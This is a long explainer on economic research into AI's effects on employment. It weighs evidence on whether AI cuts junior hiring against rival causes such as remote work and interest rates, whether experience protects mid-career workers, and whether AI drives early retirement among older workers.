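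The overlap between the two measures can create an apparent effect of AI. If both are on the same scale, and their ordinary correlation is also about 0.77, then a regression that leaves out remote work gives

apparent effect of AI = true effect of AI + 0.77 × true effect of remote work

If remote work lowered the junior share by 5 points and AI had no effect, AI would still appear to lower it by almost 4 points. Remote work would likewise appear to lower the share if only AI did. Separating the two effects therefore depends on the minority of occupations that score high on AI exposure and low on remote work, or the reverse. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are fairly exposed to AI but mostly cannot work from home. Many lawyers, therapists and sales managers can work from home and are less exposed to AI.

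In a regression with two overlapping measures, the more accurate one tends to absorb the effect of the other. The remote-work measure records what employers offered, while the AI measure predicts what software could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI scores and concluded that only implausibly large errors could produce their result. They had no record of which employers had adopted AI.

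They did have a record of which firms had offered home working in 2021–22. When they matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, those that had offered home working hired relatively fewer juniors in 2023–25 than those that had not. This is stronger evidence than the occupation scores, but firms that offer home working may also be quicker to adopt AI.

David Deming, an economist at Harvard University, argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work broke junior jobs into separate pieces and put routine office tasks into machine-readable form. If so, remote work and AI are successive steps in the same process, and a regression that controls for remote work removes part of AI's effect.

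*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. In occupations that people cannot do from home, the unemployment rates of younger and older graduates have differed little, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If remote work were not the problem, young graduates in those occupations should have fallen behind older ones too.

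AI exposure did not explain the divergence between 2022 and 2024, but Emma Harrington stresses in Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) that this could change. Most of that period came before the decline seen in within-firm comparisons. The study also measures unemployment, which doesn't count graduates who settle for jobs less exposed to AI. Remote work could therefore explain most of the rise in graduate unemployment without explaining most of the employment gap in exposed occupations.

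Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their payroll data, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Controlling for remote work reduced the estimated employment gap at ages 22–25 only from −0.179 to −0.152. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. When the team followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

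The studies may disagree because they define "junior" differently. The payroll study uses age, while the résumé data use a rank inferred from job title and work history. A 24-year-old senior analyst would therefore count as junior in the payroll study but senior in the résumé data. The samples also differ. The résumé data cover four countries and overrepresent LinkedIn users, while the payroll data cover only the US and overrepresent large employers. Until someone applies both definitions to the same workers, neither result can rule out the other.

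In Sweden, among jobs that people cannot do from home, advertisements fell by about 21% more in occupations exposed to AI than in others after ChatGPT's release. There was no such gap among jobs that people can do from home. Remote work therefore cannot explain the pattern, although the figures cover vacancies at all levels of seniority, not just junior ones.

Timing is a problem for the remote-work explanation as well. Millions of people began working from home in spring 2020, but Lambert and Schindler date the sharp fall in the junior share of hires to late 2022. The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could have hidden the effect, since employers short of staff take beginners even when training them is hard. Firms may also have needed time to notice that beginners were learning less at home.

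### Education

In the Stanford payroll data, adjusting for education weakens the apparent link with AI more than any other adjustment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with a similar share of college graduates, the estimate for ages 22–25 shrinks from −0.18 to −0.09 and is only marginally significant. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, it is −0.08 and no longer significant. Among firms observed only since 2021, the education control alone shrinks the estimate from −0.19 to −0.06.

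A made-up example shows how this can happen. In occupations that need no degree, young people's employment grows by 5% where exposure is low and falls by 5% where it is high. Nearly all graduate occupations are highly exposed, and young people's employment in them falls by 15%. If graduate occupations make up two thirds of the highly exposed group, employment in that group falls by about 12%, which puts it 17 points behind the low-exposure group. Comparing only occupations with similar education leaves a gap of 10 points, because the steeper fall in graduate jobs is then counted as an effect of education.

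That attribution is correct if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, hurt graduates' job prospects. But if AI is replacing the knowledge colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect from the estimate, as in the test of codified knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −0.18 and −0.09 as the ends of a range.

The data are little help in choosing between them. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35% college graduates, so there are no unexposed graduate occupations to show how young graduates would have fared without AI. For graduate jobs, the controlled estimate has to rely on moderately exposed occupations and on the assumption that education matters equally at every level of exposure.

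A problem confined to graduates probably does not fully explain the fall in junior hiring, because the exposure gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, where it even extends to workers aged up to 30.

### The pandemic boom and earlier slumps

Frank and colleagues document in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that exposed jobs were already declining relative to other jobs before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same in their data. In 2020, lockdowns closed restaurants and shops while much office work continued at home, so young people's employment in exposed occupations rose sharply relative to less exposed ones. The relative decline that followed, before ChatGPT's release, could have been this advantage disappearing.

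To see how much of the later decline this could explain, they measured the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles against its average for 2018–19:

| Period | Exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | About 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

Exposed occupations fell 30 points from the peak. The first 13 points returned them to their pre-pandemic level, and the other 17 took them below it. If the end of the boom fully explained the decline, it should have stopped around November 2022. The further decline is good evidence against a simple return to normal, but the baseline is short, at two years. Firms that had overhired could also have recruited unusually few people for some time afterwards.

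Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in earlier slumps. Using government employment records, they compared workers aged 22–24 with those aged 35–44 in industries that are now highly exposed to AI and in all others. They calculated

gap = (young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)

where each term is the change in the logarithm of employment. A change of −0.143, for example, is a fall of about 13%. Subtracting the older workers removes any proportional change common to both age groups as a whole. It does not fully remove shocks to particular industries if young and older workers are spread differently across the industries in each group. The table gives their results for 21 states with records going back far enough.

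| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Gap | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The recent gap is between the two earlier ones in size, and generative AI cannot have caused either of those. Young workers in these industries apparently suffer whenever hiring is weak. A gap of this size therefore does not point specifically to AI, though it looks alarming in isolation.

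After 2001 and 2008, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, but this time their employment has held steady or grown slightly, as has total US employment. Meng and Chen also calculated the gap for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not include the recession. Almost all the results were between −0.084 and +0.083, so a gap of −0.178 would be very unusual outside a slump. Either hiring has slumped while existing employees kept their jobs, or something new has affected young workers.

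Another of their tests weakens the evidence for a link to AI exposure. They repeatedly reassigned the exposure labels at random among industries within the same broad sector, such as finance. About 12% of these reassignments produced a gap at least as large as the real one. So the data don't rule out that whole sectors have stopped hiring young people for reasons unrelated to how much of each industry's work AI could do.

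In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens tried to separate the causes of the recent deterioration. They related young people's employment in each state and month to job openings, job ads requiring AI skills, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's federal employment. The employment rate at ages 18–24 fell by 2.2 percentage points after April 2023. The decline in job openings contributed most to that fall, while growing demand for AI skills accounted for about one point, or 45%.

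Rodgers and Kassens count advertisements that ask for skills such as machine learning, and they interpret the 45% as a sign that employers are demanding more of beginners. It is not an estimate of how many jobs AI has taken. Firms that use AI to do juniors' work don't need to advertise for such skills, and if those firms post fewer vacancies, the calculation attributes the loss to the general decline in openings.

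Their results for recent graduates also suggest caution. That group's employment rate fell by 3.2 points. In their estimates, fewer job openings lowered the rate by 2.6 points and AI-related advertisements lowered it by 0.8, but the contraction of manufacturing raised it by 2.2, which is hard to believe. The five factors together predict a fall of only 1.1 points, a third of the actual fall. Several of the factors changed at the same time, and the method may not have separated their effects well.

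### Data that would settle the question

The American payroll data include hires and departures but identify firms only by anonymous codes, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot match them to data on which firms use AI. Sweden's registers cover every employee but do not record AI use. Danish researchers have linked employment records to a survey of chatbot use, but those employment records stop at the end of 2024.

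According to Meng and Chen, researchers still need data on each employer's vacancies, whom it hired, whether it replaced people who left, and why jobs ended. They also need records, made before the employer's hiring decisions, of when it began using AI and for which tasks. They could then check, for example, whether a firm stopped recruiting trainee accountants before or after software took over the reconciliations those trainees used to do.

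Researchers could use the same records to test the other explanations. If interest rates were responsible, junior hiring should have fallen most at firms that depend on borrowing and recovered as rates came down, whether or not those firms used AI. If remote work were responsible, junior hiring should recover where staff return to the office. Firms that hire fewer beginners because they expect to use AI later would be harder to identify, since the cut would come before any recorded use. Hiring plans and budgets could help identify them.

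Even then, firms that adopt AI early would differ from those that wait. The most convincing evidence would come from a large employer that introduced AI agents at some offices before others, in an order unrelated to the offices' staffing needs, and let each office decide how many beginners to hire.

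## Whether experience goes on protecting mid-career workers

Experienced workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs, whatever caused the fall in junior hiring. Some economists expect this to last because they think AI makes judgement and tacit knowledge more valuable, since someone has to decide what the software should do and notice when it is wrong. Others think experience protects people only until AI agents can do longer and less structured work, and that mid-career workers would then face the same losses as junior workers, a few years later.

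Both views predict what has happened so far, so the age pattern does not show which is right. More useful evidence would show whether losses are moving up the age range, whether employers want additional experienced workers or are just keeping the ones they have, and how quickly AI is taking on longer tasks.

### Employment from age 26

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment at ages 35–49 in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the three less exposed quintiles, growth ranged from 5% to 16% across the age groups, so mid-career workers in exposed jobs did about as well as workers in less exposed ones. The 10% figure probably overstates growth nationwide, because employment at the firms in the sample grew faster than national employment. Comparisons between occupations in the sample are more reliable.

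The table shows employment growth in exposed occupations minus growth in the least exposed quintile, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Age | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −19.3* | −16.4* |
| 26–30 | −7.4* | −8.7* |
| 31–34 | −3.0 | −5.8* |
| 35–40 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| 41–49 | +1.7 | +5.8* |
| 50 and over | −1.7 | +1.7 |

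The gap narrows gradually, and people in their late twenties have also lost ground. As in the imaginary firm, the original shortfall may be moving up the age range, since most people aged 22–25 in November 2022 were 26–29 by June 2026. The losses among people in their late twenties therefore need not mean that employers value a few years' experience less than they did. If the shortfall is moving up, it will reach workers in their thirties around 2030, even if employers' views of experienced staff never change.

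Controlling for education weakens these results too. Among workers aged 26–30, the gap in the most exposed quintile shrinks to 1.4 points and is no longer significant. In the second most exposed quintile, the gain among workers aged 41–49 falls to 4 points and is also no longer significant.

In occupations that employ few graduates, the gap extends up to age 30, which leads Brynjolfsson and colleagues to suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less well. A clerk who started at 18 can have 12 years' experience by 30, considerably more than a graduate of the same age. Another possible explanation is that people enter these occupations at many ages, so a cut in hiring affects older workers as well as the youngest.

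### How people of different ages fare where AI is in use

The strongest evidence that AI complements experience comes from the regression that separates automating from complementary use of Claude. The estimates below show the percentage-point difference in employment growth associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use. The first figure uses conversation data published in March 2025, and the second uses data published between September 2025 and April 2026.

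| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* / −8.4* | +1.6 / −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* / −4.1* | +1.0 / −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 / −1.8 | +1.4 / −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 / −1.8* | +0.4 / −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 / −0.8 | +2.4* / +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 / −0.4 | +1.5 / +1.4* |

The association with automating use is weaker at older ages, but at 35–40 it is statistically significant in the later data. This is only slight evidence that losses have reached mid-career. The estimate hardly changed between the two sets of data and became significant mainly because it was more precise. Both columns also use the same employment growth, from November 2022 to June 2026, so the second estimate does not describe a later period.

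Complementary use of AI is associated with faster employment growth among workers aged 41–49 and, less strongly, among those aged 50 and over. These gains are small, but in the March 2025 data, employment of people aged 50 and over grew 3.7 points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in total use. An occupation one standard deviation higher in both complementary and total use would therefore have had about 2 points less employment growth in that age group. The estimate for total use in the later data is too imprecise to show whether this still holds.

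### A hiring experiment with German managers

Seniority itself might protect mid-career workers, or they might be safer because they do more complex work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested how much complexity matters by surveying 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software companies, media agencies and tax consultancies. The questionnaires went to chief executives in summer 2026.

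The managers imagined that their firm had a lasting need for extra capacity for typical entry-level work. About half of them, chosen at random, read that the work involved standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data. The rest read that it involved tasks such as preparing individual recommendations, which required professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving. All then rated how likely their firm would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

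The managers' average answer was 3.2 for standardised tasks. It was 0.54 points lower for complex tasks, after adjusting for differences between the firms and managers. Since every manager was considering an entry-level post, seniority cannot explain the difference. This is only partly reassuring for mid-career workers, because someone who has reconciled accounts for 20 years may be no safer than a beginner doing the same work.

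Managers also rated the importance of human review of AI output at 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised tasks, and 0.15 points higher for complex ones. That should favour people with enough experience to spot mistakes.

However, firms that already used more kinds of AI were more willing to use it instead of hiring. Each additional kind, out of six in the questionnaire, went with an increase of 0.26 points, so two more would offset nearly all of the reduction for complex work. Complexity reduced willingness about as much among heavier users as among other firms, but the heavier users started from a higher level. Firms that are keen on AI may be more willing both to adopt more kinds of it and to use it instead of hiring.

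Before reading about the imaginary vacancy, managers had said how they expected AI to affect their own firm's hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Firms that expected AI to decrease their hiring of experienced staff outnumbered those that expected an increase by about five to two, although Rost and Stephany had predicted the opposite. Managers do expect hiring to shift towards experienced staff, but only because they expect to cut junior hiring more.

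These are forecasts, and they count firms instead of jobs, so a few firms that hired heavily could outweigh many small cuts. Some managers may also be blaming AI for problems in their business. Among firms with falling revenue that expected a further fall, 41% thought AI would reduce their hiring of experienced staff, compared with 23% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily rising.

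Some evidence suggests that demand for senior staff has already weakened. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues, who found that job advertisements in occupations more exposed to AI fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release. The fall was not significantly steeper for junior posts than for senior ones.

### Layoffs and missing office jobs

Fewer vacancies make it harder for experienced workers to change jobs or recover from a layoff, but they do not affect those who stay in their jobs. Layoffs would be a clearer sign that experience no longer protects people. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Hyman and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give no breakdown by age, but most employed graduates are well past 25, so a general rise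 in layoffs would affect many mid-career workers. However, AI may not be the cause, since California has many technology firms, which may have been cutting staff they hired during the pandemic boom.

The Californian result could be consistent with the payroll data, even though separations in that data have fallen at all ages since 2022. Separations include quits as well as layoffs. For example, a firm might lose 20% of its staff to quits and 5% to layoffs each year. If quits fall to 12% because there are few jobs to move to, and layoffs rise to 7%, total separations fall from 25% to 19%. Payroll records that show only when someone leaves can't show whether this has happened.

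*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report on office jobs by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people not being hired, and says higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed alongside AI.

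The 1.5 million figure covers workers of all ages and depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, so it is not a count of young people shut out of office work. The report's evidence on beginners comes from job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, but the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

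A change of that size can occur alongside a large fall in vacancies for experienced people. Suppose an industry advertises 100 jobs, 20 of them entry-level, then cuts the total to 80 while the entry-level share falls by 5%, from 20% to 19%. Entry-level vacancies drop from 20 to about 15, or by 24%, and other vacancies drop from 80 to about 65, or by 19%. About three quarters of the lost vacancies are for experienced people.

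Mid-career Americans as a whole are still doing well. *Frozen job ladder*, an analysis by the Canadian bank RBC, reports that the US employment rate for ages 30–54 has kept rising since the pandemic, to 81%. The rate for ages 22–27 peaked near 76% in 2022, then slipped to about 74%. These figures cover every occupation, so they would not show if a mid-career office worker had taken a job in a shop.

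### Middle managers and pay for experience

Many people move into management in mid-career, and firms that employ fewer juniors need fewer people to supervise them. If each manager supervises eight people, a firm that shrinks from 400 staff to 360 needs 45 managers instead of 50. AI could therefore reduce demand for middle managers even if it cannot do their work. But managers may also take on new work. Rost and Stephany describe how senior staff could delegate tasks to AI and check the results, as they once did with a junior team.

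There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Amazon said in early 2026 that it was cutting 16,000 corporate jobs to remove layers of bureaucracy. QOSHE's *White-collar payrolls have now contracted for 31 straight months* (2026) describes Amazon as the latest of several companies to target managers. Firms removed layers of management long before generative AI, so such announcements do not show that AI is responsible.

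Job advertisements suggest that senior work is also exposed to AI. Wang and colleagues find that senior posts contain more tasks that AI could speed up than junior or intermediate posts do. Average exposure in senior advertisements has fallen since late 2023, and about 71% of that fall came from firms changing which jobs they advertised. At the intermediate level, firms changed the mix of jobs and rewrote the remaining ones to about the same extent. But advertisements rarely cover the tacit knowledge that senior employees use.

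If AI were making experience more valuable, the pay premium for experience should be growing. In the US payroll data, starting pay for older recruits has risen slightly faster in exposed jobs than in others, as this would predict. But employers may have become choosier about the older people they recruit, which would raise average starting pay without changing what a given person could earn. The slower pay growth among people who stayed with one employer in exposed jobs also affected experienced workers.

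Experienced workers often need an offer from another firm to get a substantial pay rise. A Revelio Labs analysis, reported by Learning News, finds that job switching among US white-collar workers has fallen sharply since 2022 and wage growth has weakened. Employers have cut junior hiring more than mid-level and senior hiring, so they can favour experience without paying much more for it.

Careers can also stall while employment looks healthy. CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall* reports on a study of 1.3 million mid-career professionals, 24.2% of whom had gone at least five years without a promotion or meaningful raise. The study covers 25 years, so AI cannot explain most of these stalls, but the headcounts economists use to track AI's effects would not show an increase in them.

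Job advertisements suggest that employers want more judgement. The consultancy PwC analysed over a billion of them from 27 countries, according to *AI upends entry level job market*. Between 2019 and 2025, AI-exposed entry-level roles advertised with skills such as leadership and critical judgement grew by 35%, while comparable roles advertised without them shrank by 10%. But the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, and an employer can ask for judgement in an advertisement without paying extra for it.

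### Longer tasks and slow organisations

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In March 2025 the best models could manage tasks of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months.

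The Stanford payroll comparison covers 43 months, and for the first 28 the best models could do at most about an hour's work at that success rate. Many of a junior employee's tasks are that short, but an experienced employee may be responsible for a project that takes weeks. Mid-career workers may have kept their jobs during that period simply because their tasks were too long for AI. Their employment up to mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when agents can work on a project for weeks.

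If the 3.6-month doubling continued from 27 hours, the length of task that models can complete half the time would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months, a working month in about ten, and a working year in under two years. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and an agent that fails half the time is useful only if someone can tell when it has failed.

Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person has to redo every failed attempt from scratch, delegation saves time when

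c + (1 − p) × T < T, or c < p × T

Delegating an eight-hour task to AI at a 50% success rate saves time only if checking the result takes less than four hours. A programmer may be able to test new code in one hour, which makes the expected total 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours instead of eight. A strategy for keeping a difficult client might take five hours to check, so delegating it would take nine hours. At a 90% success rate, it would take 5.8 hours, which would also save time.

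Experienced people would do much of this checking, so the first view could be right that AI needs their judgement. But in the programming example, the firm needs 37.5% fewer hours for the same work, so it could need fewer experienced programmers unless it takes on more projects. This may be why managers in the German survey wanted human review and still expected to hire fewer experienced staff.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that changes in people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They expect AI to keep improving fast but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, METR's task lengths are a poor guide to when a firm will hand an account manager's or department head's work to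 AI. The firm first has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, give agents access to its records and persuade clients to accept the change.

Slow reorganisation could also explain why the losses began with young workers. A company can leave a junior vacancy unfilled without reorganising anything, but to replace a department head it has to hand that person's decisions and contacts to others. If so, mid-career workers are protected partly because established firms are hard to reorganise, and they could lose that part of their protection as firms learn how to do it.

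New firms do not have to reorganise to use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more technical and more senior workforces. An experienced engineer may therefore be more likely than a graduate to be hired by one, but each start-up has fewer jobs to offer.

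## Whether AI is pushing older workers into early retirement

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal ran a story headlined "The Workers Opting to Retire Instead of Taking On AI". It described people near the end of their careers who had adapted to one new technology after another and didn't want to learn the next. Newswav's summary of the story adds that only 37.2% of Americans aged 55 and over were in the workforce that March. That figure is weak evidence about AI because the group includes people in their eighties and nineties, and the share falls as the large baby-boom generation moves through its sixties and seventies, even if people of each age work as much as before. The share among 55–64-year-olds is 66.3%, according to Generations, a journal of the American Society on Aging.

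AI could change the end of a career in three ways. Employers may lay off older workers because software now does their work. Older workers may leave to avoid learning the tools. Or AI may make their jobs easier or better paid, so that they stay longer. The first two shorten careers, but workers who choose to leave, unlike those who are laid off, have usually worked out that they can afford to.

### Exits from work since ChatGPT

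Sanzenbacher, an economist at Boston College, looked for these effects in the Current Population Survey. The survey interviews people monthly for four months, then for another four after an eight-month break. He checked whether people aged 55 and over who were employees at their fourth interview were still working at their last, a year later. The fourth interviews took place between January 2014 and April 2025. He excluded people whose last interview fell in the worst of the pandemic or whose two interviews were on either side of ChatGPT's release.

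The Digital Planet initiative at Tufts University gives each occupation an exposure score from 0 to 100. The score combines Eloundou and colleagues' measure of exposure to language models, the share of tasks that suit machine learning more generally, and how well AI can imitate the abilities the job requires. Web designers score 100 and workers who load rock in mines score 0. The average in the sample is 54, with a standard deviation of 18.

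People in exposed jobs already tended to work longer before ChatGPT, since office work is less physical and better paid. Sanzenbacher therefore entered exposure twice. In simplified form, he estimated

chance of leaving work = a × exposure + b × (exposure, if first observed after ChatGPT's release) + personal and job characteristics

Here a is the earlier difference between more and less exposed jobs, and b is how much that difference changed. The table gives the results in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. An asterisk marks changes significant at the 10% level.

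| Situation a year later | Before ChatGPT | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | −0.55 | +0.50* |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28* |
| Neither working nor looking for work | −0.54 | +0.28 |
| Retired, by their own account (part of the row above) | +0.11 | +0.02 |

An extra half a percentage point means one more person in 200 leaves work each year. This increase almost cancels the advantage that jobs exposed to AI used to have.

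For computer programmers, the model predicts that the share of older workers who are out of work a year later rises from 8.7% to 11.1%. For accountants it rises from 9.9% to 12.1%, and for painters only from 13.5% to 13.7%, so programmers would still be less likely than painters to stop working. These predictions are based on the pattern across all occupations and don't show how many programmers actually left. If the effect levels off at high exposure, the 11.1% for programmers is too high.

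Sanzenbacher warns that cuts in government research funding may have hit exposed jobs especially hard, which would exaggerate the effect of AI. Growth at AI start-ups may hide part of that effect. Other explanations for the fall in junior hiring apply here too, since the end of the post-pandemic boom hurt office jobs in general. The study also covers only people aged 55 and over, so it can't show whether they are doing worse than, say, 40-year-olds in the same jobs.

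### Leaving by choice or losing the job

These results fit poorly with the headline. If many people were retiring to avoid AI, declared retirements should have risen most in exposed jobs, but they hardly changed. The clearest increase is in unemployment, which excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

In *Is AI Causing More Early Retirements?*, from AARP, the American membership organisation for people aged 50 and over, Sanzenbacher himself leans towards the other reading, saying that "people just get out of town" because they don't want to learn something new. His estimates are partly consistent with this. A bookkeeper who quits to look for a job without AI counts as unemployed, and the estimated rise in people neither working nor looking for work is as large as the rise in unemployment, though less certain. But people who call themselves retired account for hardly any of the rise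 in those neither working nor looking. The rest could be ill, caring for relatives, or discouraged after a long search.

Unemployment can also rise because people take longer to find another job, even if job losses don't increase. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (Pizzinelli and Tavares, 2025) reports that in the 2010s, unemployed college-educated men aged 55–69 had about an 18% chance of finding work each month, compared with 27% for those aged 21–34. If those chances stayed constant and nobody stopped looking, about 9% of the older group would still be unemployed after a year, compared with 2% of the younger group. A modest slowdown in hiring could therefore leave noticeably more older people without work when last surveyed.

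### How unemployment turns into retirement

A 61-year-old who loses a job rarely retires right away, but may do so after a long search has reduced their savings and they have turned 62, when they can claim Social Security, the US public pension. Sanzenbacher's data end at the one-year mark, so they don't count anyone who gives up looking for work after that as retired.

Munnell, Rutledge and Sanzenbacher (2019), in *Retiring Earlier Than Planned*, followed people for longer, using surveys from 1992 to 2012 of 3,941 Americans who had been working at about age 58. They compared when each person planned to retire with when they did. About 37% retired at least a year early. More than half of those who had planned to work until 66 or later retired earlier than planned.

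Losing a job and not finding another raised the chance of retiring early by 27.6 percentage points. Losing a job and finding a new one lowered it by 6.6 points. The first figure partly reflects how the groups are defined, because someone who responds to a layoff by retiring doesn't look for work and so ends up in the group without a new job. Combining the groups removes this problem. Of the sample, 8.3% lost a job without finding another and 4.3% lost one and found another, so the average effect of a job loss was

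(8.3 × 27.6 − 4.3 × 6.6) / 12.6 ≈ 16 percentage points

The effect on the people concerned is still large, but job loss is too rare to explain most early retirement. If everyone who lost a job had found another, the share retiring early would have been only 2.3 percentage points lower, compared with 4.8 points lower if everyone had been in perfect health. By the same arithmetic, if AI doubled the number of people who lose a job and don't find another, the share retiring early would rise only from 37% to about 39%. All the events in the study together explain about a quarter of early retirements.

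Long job searches are common among people over 55. They make up about 35% of people unemployed for more than 24 weeks, according to an April 2025 analysis cited in *Economists have found an answer to slowing cognitive decline* (Rogelberg, 2026). The article also describes research linking the loss of work to faster cognitive decline, a harm that earnings figures don't measure.

### Why employment over 50 can hold up while exits rise

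The US payroll data show no significant employment gap between more and less exposed workers aged 50 and over, and in Sweden employment of over-50s in exposed jobs has risen slightly. Neither result contradicts Sanzenbacher's, because the number of older people in an occupation also depends on hiring and on how many existing staff turn 50.

Imagine two occupations, each with 1,000 workers aged 55 and over:

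| Over one year | Less exposed occupation | Exposed occupation, before ChatGPT | Exposed occupation, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 55+ at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Existing staff who turn 55 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| People hired at 55 or over | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| People who stop working | −125 | −120 | −125 |
| Workers aged 55+ at the end | 1,025 | 1,030 | 1,025 |

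Sanzenbacher compares the last two columns and finds five extra exits. In a payroll study that compares the two occupations after ChatGPT, both grow by 2.5%, so there is no gap. If employers in the exposed occupation also hired ten more experienced people, its older workforce would grow faster than the other occupation's, even though more of its older workers were losing their jobs.

Total separations in the payroll data can also fall because fewer people are changing employers, even as more people leave work altogether. The study's oldest group starts at age 50, when few people are close to retiring, which dilutes any effect on those in their sixties.

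### What happened when computers arrived

Research on the spread of office computers seems to conflict on whether they led older workers to retire early. *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* (Friedberg, 2003) found that people who used computers at work retired later than those who didn't. *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2021) found that computers pushed some older people out of work early. Both findings can be true, since people who learn a new technology may stay in work while those who don't are driven out.

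Comparing computer users with non-users doesn't by itself show that computer use delays retirement, because planning to retire late may lead people to use computers. Someone who plans to work until 68 has more reason to learn a spreadsheet program than someone leaving at 62. Friedberg accepts that this happens but concludes that using a computer also led people to postpone retirement. She also found that how soon older people would retire, more than their age, kept them from using computers.

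Hudomiet and Willis avoided the problem by comparing whole groups. They used US survey data from 1984 to 2017 to estimate, for each kind of job,

knowledge gap = share of workers aged 40–49 using computers − share of workers aged 50–69 using them

*The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of secretaries. If 70% of those in their forties used word processors and 60% of older ones did, the gap was 10 percentage points. A gap of that size raised the share of older workers leaving the labour force each year by 1 to 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 8%, and lowered older workers' annual wages by 2.5% to 7%. Women, office workers and people aged 60–64 were among those most affected. The effect was temporary because older workers caught up by the mid-2010s.

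Older workers who fell behind on computers left the labour force, and unemployment did not rise. Sanzenbacher's results for the period since ChatGPT show almost the reverse, with the clearest rise in unemployment and declared retirement flat. Programmers all used computers even in the 1980s, so they never had a knowledge gap with them, but they now have one of the largest predicted increases in exits. Difficulty with new tools is unlikely to explain that increase. Weaker demand for their work, whether because of AI or the slump in technology hiring, is more plausible.

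### AI use, training and age bias

Older workers use AI less. AARP cites a study by researchers at the St. Louis Fed, Vanderbilt and Harvard in which fewer than 18% of workers aged 50–64 used it at work, compared with more than 30% of those aged 30–49. If AI had the same effect as computers, a 12-point gap within an occupation would add 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points to the yearly exit rate. But the gap in the study covers the whole workforce, so part of it comes from older and younger people doing different jobs.

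Alexander Bick, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how much workers stand to gain from learning, not to a lack of ability. If a tool takes 40 hours to master and then saves an hour a week, a worker needs 40 weeks to recover the time, which is too long for someone retiring in six months. A 57-year-old with ten years left has almost as much reason to learn it as a 35-year-old, though an employer may not think so.

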